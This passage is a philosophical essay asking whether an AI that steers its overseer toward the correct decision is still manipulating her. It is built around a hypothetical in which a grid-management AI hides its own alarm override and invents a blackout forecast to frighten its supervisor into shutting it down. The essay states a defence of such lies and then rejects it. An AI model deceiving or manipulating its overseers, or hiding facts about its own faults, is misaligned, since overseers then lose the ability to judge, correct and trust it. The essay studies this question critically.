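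Or the AI could tell the supervisor that it has left something out and why. She could then ask for it, so a bad omission would be easier to correct. However, Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he finds rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A notice about the commands should therefore appear only in the supervisor's copy. As for the recording, if the AI told her that it had omitted something too upsetting for her, she might imagine something worse. It could instead say plainly that the safety office holds a recording of an emergency call that doesn't bear on the cause.

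The supervisor could also set the rule herself before anything goes wrong. She might decide, for example, not to hear any emergency calls until she has determined the cause of an outage. When she sets the rule, nobody knows whether the next outage will be the AI's fault, so nobody can shape the rule to suit the answer. Bostrom makes a related point about social policies, which may lose support once selfish people know that they will never need them.

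Such a rule keeps good evidence from her when a call contains something nobody foresaw, such as a caller mentioning that the lights were already flickering an hour before the storm. She could allow exceptions, but if the AI alone decided on them, nobody could check whether it had done so honestly. Bowen, Kreps and Skrzypacz (2013), in *Rules With Discretion and Local Information*, study when a community can allow exceptions to a simple rule because a second party shares the information and can confirm that an exception is warranted. Here, a colleague could listen to the calls. Ten six-minute calls would take him an hour, a small burden compared with another outage.

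Under the strictest rule, the AI could never withhold facts about itself from its overseer. It would have to tell her about the override and the commands, though it could still leave the recording to someone else. She would need a private channel for the commands, or all 60 readers of the report would learn them too. The rule would also have to define carefully which facts are about the AI. Whether the AI overrode the alarm before the storm arrived is such a fact, but the storm itself is not.

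This rule will sometimes lead her to a worse decision. Suppose the log contains the AI's note "hospital not a priority", written because the hospital's generator was already running. Without that explanation, she might retrain a sound AI, a loss of 20. The AI should add the explanation and let her check the generator's records, but it shouldn't delete the note. The rule seems worth keeping even if she sometimes misjudges such a note, because the facts an AI has most reason to hide are the ones that would show it needs correcting, and missing one of those means a loss of 50.

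## Whether steering someone to the right verdict can still be manipulation

An AI that tells the grid supervisor everything about itself will sometimes lead her to a worse decision than a well-chosen lie would. Suppose the AI overrode the alarm on an overheating transformer and would do so again, and these facts support shutting it down. The AI predicts that she would order the shutdown if she took this in, but that on Friday, tired and unmoved by small probabilities, she will skim the entry about the override and leave the system running. So it omits the override and invents a forecast in which a children's ward loses power on Saturday night. The forecast frightens her into ordering the shutdown.

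If matching the informed verdict is enough to make influence acceptable, the AI has a defence:

1. Influence on a decision is wrong only if it leads a person away from what she would conclude if she were informed.
2. The forecast leads the supervisor to what she would conclude if she were informed.
3. So the forecast is not wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true in the example, so anyone who objects to the forecast has to reject the first. Pointing out that the AI lied isn't enough. A defender can reply that lies are wrong because they lead people to decisions they would reject if they knew more, and that this lie didn't do that.

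### Whether the forecast is manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. Philosophers disagree about both. On the first, most treat manipulation as a way of getting around a person's reason, as a kind of trickery, or as pressure short of coercion.

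Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The forecast gives the supervisor a false belief about Saturday and draws her attention from a real transformer to an imaginary blackout. Some fear would suit her situation, but she is afraid of the wrong thing. By this definition the AI has manipulated her, even though she decided correctly.

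In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred because it looks at what the manipulator is trying to do. Other philosophers ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is faulty. The two approaches give different verdicts if a ward does lose power on Saturday for a reason the AI never considered. The supervisor's belief is then true, but the AI still tried to give her a false one. The influencer-centred approach seems better for overseers, because a report that was true by luck is no reason to trust the AI's next one.

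Anne Barnhill adds a condition to Noggle's. The person must fall short in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest, or likely aren't in the present context. The forecast still counts as manipulation, because believing in invented disasters typically doesn't serve anyone. But self-interest is an odd measure for an overseer, since her decision mostly affects other people. We could instead ask whether such beliefs typically help her do her job, and the forecast would still count because they don't.

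Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, is harder to apply. The AI frightened the supervisor only because the facts supported a shutdown, and would otherwise have written a calm report. In that sense its influence tracked her reasons closely, although nothing she read reflected those reasons. Massimo Renzo's definition is clearer about such cases, because it covers both inducing someone not to do what she has reason to do and inducing her to do it for the wrong reason. The second applies to the supervisor, who had a good reason to shut down the AI but acted on a bad one.

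Cass Sunstein has described influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. If the supervisor panics and signs the order at once, the forecast clearly fits this description. But she might instead spend an hour working out the expected losses on Saturday night, and so reflect carefully on something false. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. When he proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025, he argued that an approximate definition would be enough.

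Michael Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who disregards whether their method reveals reasons to the other person. The AI knows that its forecast reveals nothing about the transformer and uses the forecast because it works, so it is a manipulator by this definition. Klenk's definition is useful for AI because it doesn't require a plan to lead anyone astray. A system that tried thousands of reports and kept the ones that got approved might learn to frighten its readers without anything we would call an intention.

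The defender can find some support in Robert Goodin's 1980 test, under which an interference is manipulative if it is deceptive and also goes against the putative will of the person subjected to it. The forecast is deceptive. It doesn't go against the supervisor's will if she wills only to decide as she would with all the facts, but it does if she also wills that the system she supervises not lie to her.

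### Definitions made for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary. They don't combine the axes into a single definition, because they find problems with including each one.

| Axis | What it concerns | The invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Whether influencing people this way increases the system's reward in training | Yes, if developers rewarded correct shutdowns however the AI brought them about |
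| Intent | Whether we can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective | Yes |
| Covertness | How far the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | She is almost wholly unaware |
| Harm | On one proposal, whether she would have been better off overall without it | No |

The forecast looks like a clear case of manipulation until the last row. That row also supports the defender's first premise, because the premise treats a bad result as the only thing that can be wrong with influence. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar dispute over forms that register people as organ donors unless they opt out. The forms greatly increase registrations, but one could argue that even this beneficial influence does harm by overriding people's autonomy or deliberation.

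In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) avoid the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of harm. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. They hold that this always does process harm, because it doesn't respect the person's own deliberation, but does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. The forecast therefore does process harm but, in this case, no outcome harm. They note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits certain manipulative techniques only when the techniques cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An AI that frightened its overseer into a correct decision might not break that rule.

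They also measured the two separately, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one condition the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards that also favoured one side.

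The model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. So a company can't infer from an AI's good results that it used honest means, or judge from its tactics how much they affected anyone. The reason for measuring means and results separately holds even though the experiments had low stakes and the researchers were testing their own company's model.

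### The case for well-aimed influence

Even if giving the forecast was manipulation, it wasn't necessarily morally wrong. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A common view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it.

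Manipulation can even support a person's own choice. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation generally leaves people able to choose and is often benign or even valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad. People constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments, and he thinks social life depends on it.

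We can make the grid case more favourable to the AI as well. Suppose it first sent an honest report, which the supervisor read at the end of a fourteen-hour day and put aside, and the deadline is now an hour away. If the AI does nothing more, a patient on a ventilator may die next week because the supervisor was tired. The AI can prevent this by frightening her. She will then do what she would have done after a night's sleep, and she may be grateful when she finds out what it did.

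It also isn't obvious that the AI would violate the supervisor's autonomy by frightening her, as a doctor would violate a patient's by lying. The patient's body is her own, but the supervisor has her authority for the sake of the people who need electricity. They might reasonably care more about keeping the power on than about whether she acted for the right reasons. If the AI refused to frighten her, it could seem to be risking their lives to protect her dignity.

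I think this shows that a lie to an overseer could be justified in an extreme case. It doesn't support the first premise, which implies that there was nothing wrong with the lie. If that were so, the AI would have had no reason to try the honest report first. In the original example, it never tried an honest report, although it could have put the override on page one and asked her to read it twice.

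We still need to explain why such steering is wrong. Noggle's more recent view is that manipulation induces mistakes and is bad because mistakes are bad, but a mistake that leads to the right decision may not seem very bad. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. The supervisor's claim to make the decision herself is an obvious candidate, unless the defender can show that her informed self has already made it.

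### Nudges and the search for an inner chooser

Public policy has a similar debate about nudges, small changes in presentation meant to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might say an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, because patients are then more likely to agree to it. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to a full-information test, since a nudge is supposed to lead people to the choice they would have made if they were better informed.

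Some defenders add that influence is unavoidable, since the manager must put something at eye level, the surgeon must mention one of the two rates first, and the AI must open its report with something. But the encyclopedia describes a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses this as cover for pushing a rival off the train to make him late for a job interview. The push isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, an AI has to present its facts in some order, but it shouldn't choose the order that exploits her tiredness.

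The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a different objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that when we appeal to what people would choose without their errors, we picture each person as a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, whose real preferences we could find by removing the shell. They see no good reason to think such a chooser exists.

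Suppose a diner takes cake or fruit depending on which the manager puts in front. She knows how both taste and how they affect her health, and she makes no logical error. The manager can't find out which she really prefers by correcting her mistakes, because she may have no underlying preference. If he puts the fruit in front and says that her inner self wanted it, he is attributing his own preference to her.

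This objection is weak in the forecast case. The company has told the supervisor what to aim for, and a system that ignores real overheating plainly doesn't meet that aim, so the right verdict doesn't depend on what she would choose if fully informed. The objection is much stronger when she has to decide how much blackout risk to accept for cheaper electricity. If no fact settles what her informed self would choose, an AI that steers her "towards her informed verdict" has to substitute a preference of its own. It could do this without detecting it, and she couldn't tell its preference from hers.

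### What the supervisor would have agreed to

Even where there is a definite informed verdict, we still need to explain why an imagined decision can take the place of a real one. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) asks the same question about consent. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion. Doctors would normally need her agreement, and she can't give it, but it seems to matter that she would have agreed if she could.

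It is doubtful that imagined consent justifies treating a patient, because it isn't even a weak form of consent. It also seems unnecessary. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, the doctor can treat her for that reason.

The second doubt is awkward for the AI's defender. If the forecast was acceptable because the override justified a shutdown, the supervisor's informed verdict adds nothing to the justification. By the same reasoning, the AI would have been justified in shutting itself down without involving her, or in keeping itself running whenever the facts seemed to favour that.

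Enoch replies that a person's imagined consent can matter even though she would have reasons for giving it. The patient might want to live because she enjoys life, fears death or has work to finish, and the doctor may not need to know which. Whether her imagined consent is good enough depends on why we wanted actual consent.

One reason is to avoid treating people in ways that conflict with their deepest commitments, a concern Enoch calls nonalienation. He compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a blood transfusion, a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it and a man terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is more troubling to treat the first, because her faith is part of who she is, while the second may see his fear as something to overcome. What a person would have agreed to can be a good guide here, if the imagined conditions bring out the commitments the person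 identifies with.

The other reason is sovereignty, or having the final say. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. Having salt isn't one of his deepest commitments, but the decision is his. If he has asked for it, it doesn't matter that he would have decided otherwise under different conditions. He applies the same idea to politics, where a government that acted on everyone's deep commitments but gave them no say would still be a dictatorship.

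Enoch doesn't discuss supervisors of AI, but the power to shut down an AI seems to be mostly about sovereignty. The company appointed the supervisor to give a person, rather than the AI, the final say, not to make Friday's decision express her innermost values. If that is right, her informed verdict is no substitute for a decision she makes herself.

She signed the order to prevent a disaster that the AI had made up, so the defender can't show that she made the decision just by pointing to her signature. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes describes how people ordinarily think about such cases. If Bob deceives me about what a button does and I press it, we trace the act back to Bob and regard me as his instrument. Byrnes thinks this intuition rests on a confused idea of free will, but it could still be a sensible way to assign responsibility,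 because the company needs to know whose judgment its shutdown decisions depend on.

Imagined agreement has more weight when there is no time to ask. Enoch gives the example of someone who doesn't share your language and is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Holding him back may be permissible because he would have wanted you to. Similarly, an AI might sound a fire alarm to stop a repair crew from entering a substation that is about to explode, even though nothing is burning yet. The supervisor, however, has days to read a report. If she wants to let the AI frighten her in an emergency, she can tell it so in advance, which gives it her actual consent to the method.

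### When the AI is wrong about the right verdict

So far we have assumed that the AI knows what an informed supervisor would decide. In practice it can only estimate this, and if it steers the supervisor toward its estimate, the supervisor loses the chance to judge independently, which might have revealed that the estimate was wrong.

Suppose the AI estimates the informed verdict in 100 cases and gets 5 wrong. A supervisor who judges for herself catches 4 of those errors, leaving 1. If the AI steers every verdict to its own estimate, all 5 remain. In the other 95 cases the steering does no harm, and the AI could truthfully say that she reached the right verdict.

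The calculation assumes that the steering always works, her checking uses no resources, and she never overrules the AI when it is right. The last assumption favors her, so the table relaxes it.

| | AI's errors that remain | Correct estimates she overrules | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI steers every verdict | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| She decides and never overrules a correct estimate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
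| She decides and overrules 4 correct estimates | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| She decides and overrules 10 correct estimates | 1 | 10 | 11 |

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she catches, and *f* the share of its correct estimates that she wrongly overrules. Leaving her to decide results in fewer errors when

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If the AI's error rate is 5% and she catches 80% of its errors, letting her decide produces fewer wrong verdicts than steering as long as she wrongly overrules less than about 4.2% of the AI's correct estimates. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the limit is about 0.8%. Steering will therefore produce fewer wrong verdicts once the AI is good enough at predicting informed verdicts, unless she becomes more careful too. The limit also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose all of the AI's errors would leave a faulty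 system running, doing 50 units of harm each, and each wrongful overruling does 20. In 100 estimates with a 5% error rate, she would catch 4 errors and prevent 200 units of harm, so letting her decide does less harm overall if she wrongly overrules fewer than 10 estimates.

Even if the company should let a very accurate AI steer, it first has to find out how accurate the AI is. When the supervisor decides for herself, engineers can investigate the cases where she disagrees with the AI. If the AI steers her every time, the two never disagree. The record then looks the same whether the AI was wrong in 1 case or in 50, so it gives the company no grounds for trusting the AI.

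The AI's errors may also be concentrated in these decisions. A fault that makes it underrate temperature alarms could also make it underrate the case for correcting itself. If one system manages 20 regional grids, the same fault could produce 20 wrong estimates at once, whereas 20 supervisors judging separately would be less likely to all make the same mistake.

The argument still allows the AI to give reasons. Honest persuasion can lead a supervisor astray too, but she can check the reasons she is given. If the AI argues that its override shows a fault, she can look up the log entry, call the contractor, and find that the transformer was cool. Her catch rate may fall when the AI argues well, but it doesn't have to fall to zero. With the forecast, checking the evidence would not help her find an error in the AI's real reasoning, because the AI never showed her that reasoning. To preserve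 more of her independence, the company could ask her to record a provisional verdict before she reads the AI's recommendation.

### Judging the means

If the company can't tell from the result alone that an influence was acceptable, it also needs a way to judge the means. Developers' written rules for their models suggest two ways to do this.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing them. The blackout forecast fails this test, because the AI could hardly write, "I made up this blackout so that you would shut me down," and expect the story to keep working. But it could say that it opened with the override because that was the most likely cause, without weakening its influence.

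However, influence can keep working after it is disclosed and still be illegitimate. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to their targets, and this is the main objection in the encyclopedia to defining manipulation as hidden influence. A threat works only if the victim knows about it. People in the coin-jar experiment kept following biased advisers too closely even after they learned of the bias. So it is better to ask whether the supervisor would accept the method once she understood it than whether it would still work.

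The AI's own comfort is also a weak safeguard. Byrnes notes that people who are good at influencing others mostly use that skill fully and call it inspiration or leadership. He expects that an AI that wants to avoid manipulating people, but also wants to bring about some outcome, would gradually manipulate them while telling itself that it was giving helpful counsel. So someone other than the AI should apply the test. Anthropic says it treats the constitution as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and that publishing it helps people see which behaviours are intended, but that doesn't mean Claude always behaves as intended.

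The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its own models, forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. That covers an AI that slants its report to stay in operation. The forecast is a less clear case, because the AI could claim that its only agenda was the supervisor's. The rule is safer if it forbids those methods no matter whose agenda they serve, because an AI that misjudges what she wants will still believe it is serving her.

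A third approach is to build an AI that doesn't care what she decides, so it would have no reason to invent the forecast. Carroll and colleagues describe one way to attempt this by training a system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a person's state of mind. But this is open to Byrnes's objection that a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands.

A narrower kind of indifference avoids part of the objection. The AI could aim for the supervisor to understand what happened, and be indifferent to her verdict once she does. Its developers might reward it when she correctly answers questions about the override, whichever verdict she reaches. The AI would then have a reason to explain the override to her, but no reason to frighten her into a particular verdict. Someone still has to choose the questions, and an AI that knew them in advance could teach her only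 those answers and neglect everything else she should understand.

The table applies the three approaches to four ways of influencing her.

| The AI's influence | Would it still work if disclosed? | Does it avoid an agenda of the AI's own? | Is the AI indifferent to her verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest report that opens with the override | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the AI aims only at her understanding |
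| The invented forecast | No | Arguably | No |
| Nagging her with true facts until she gives in | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Sending her all 40,000 entries without comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sending the raw log deceives nobody and doesn't push her in any direction, so a company that judged only the means would have no complaint against the AI that sent it. But she may still leave a dangerous system running because she never found the override.
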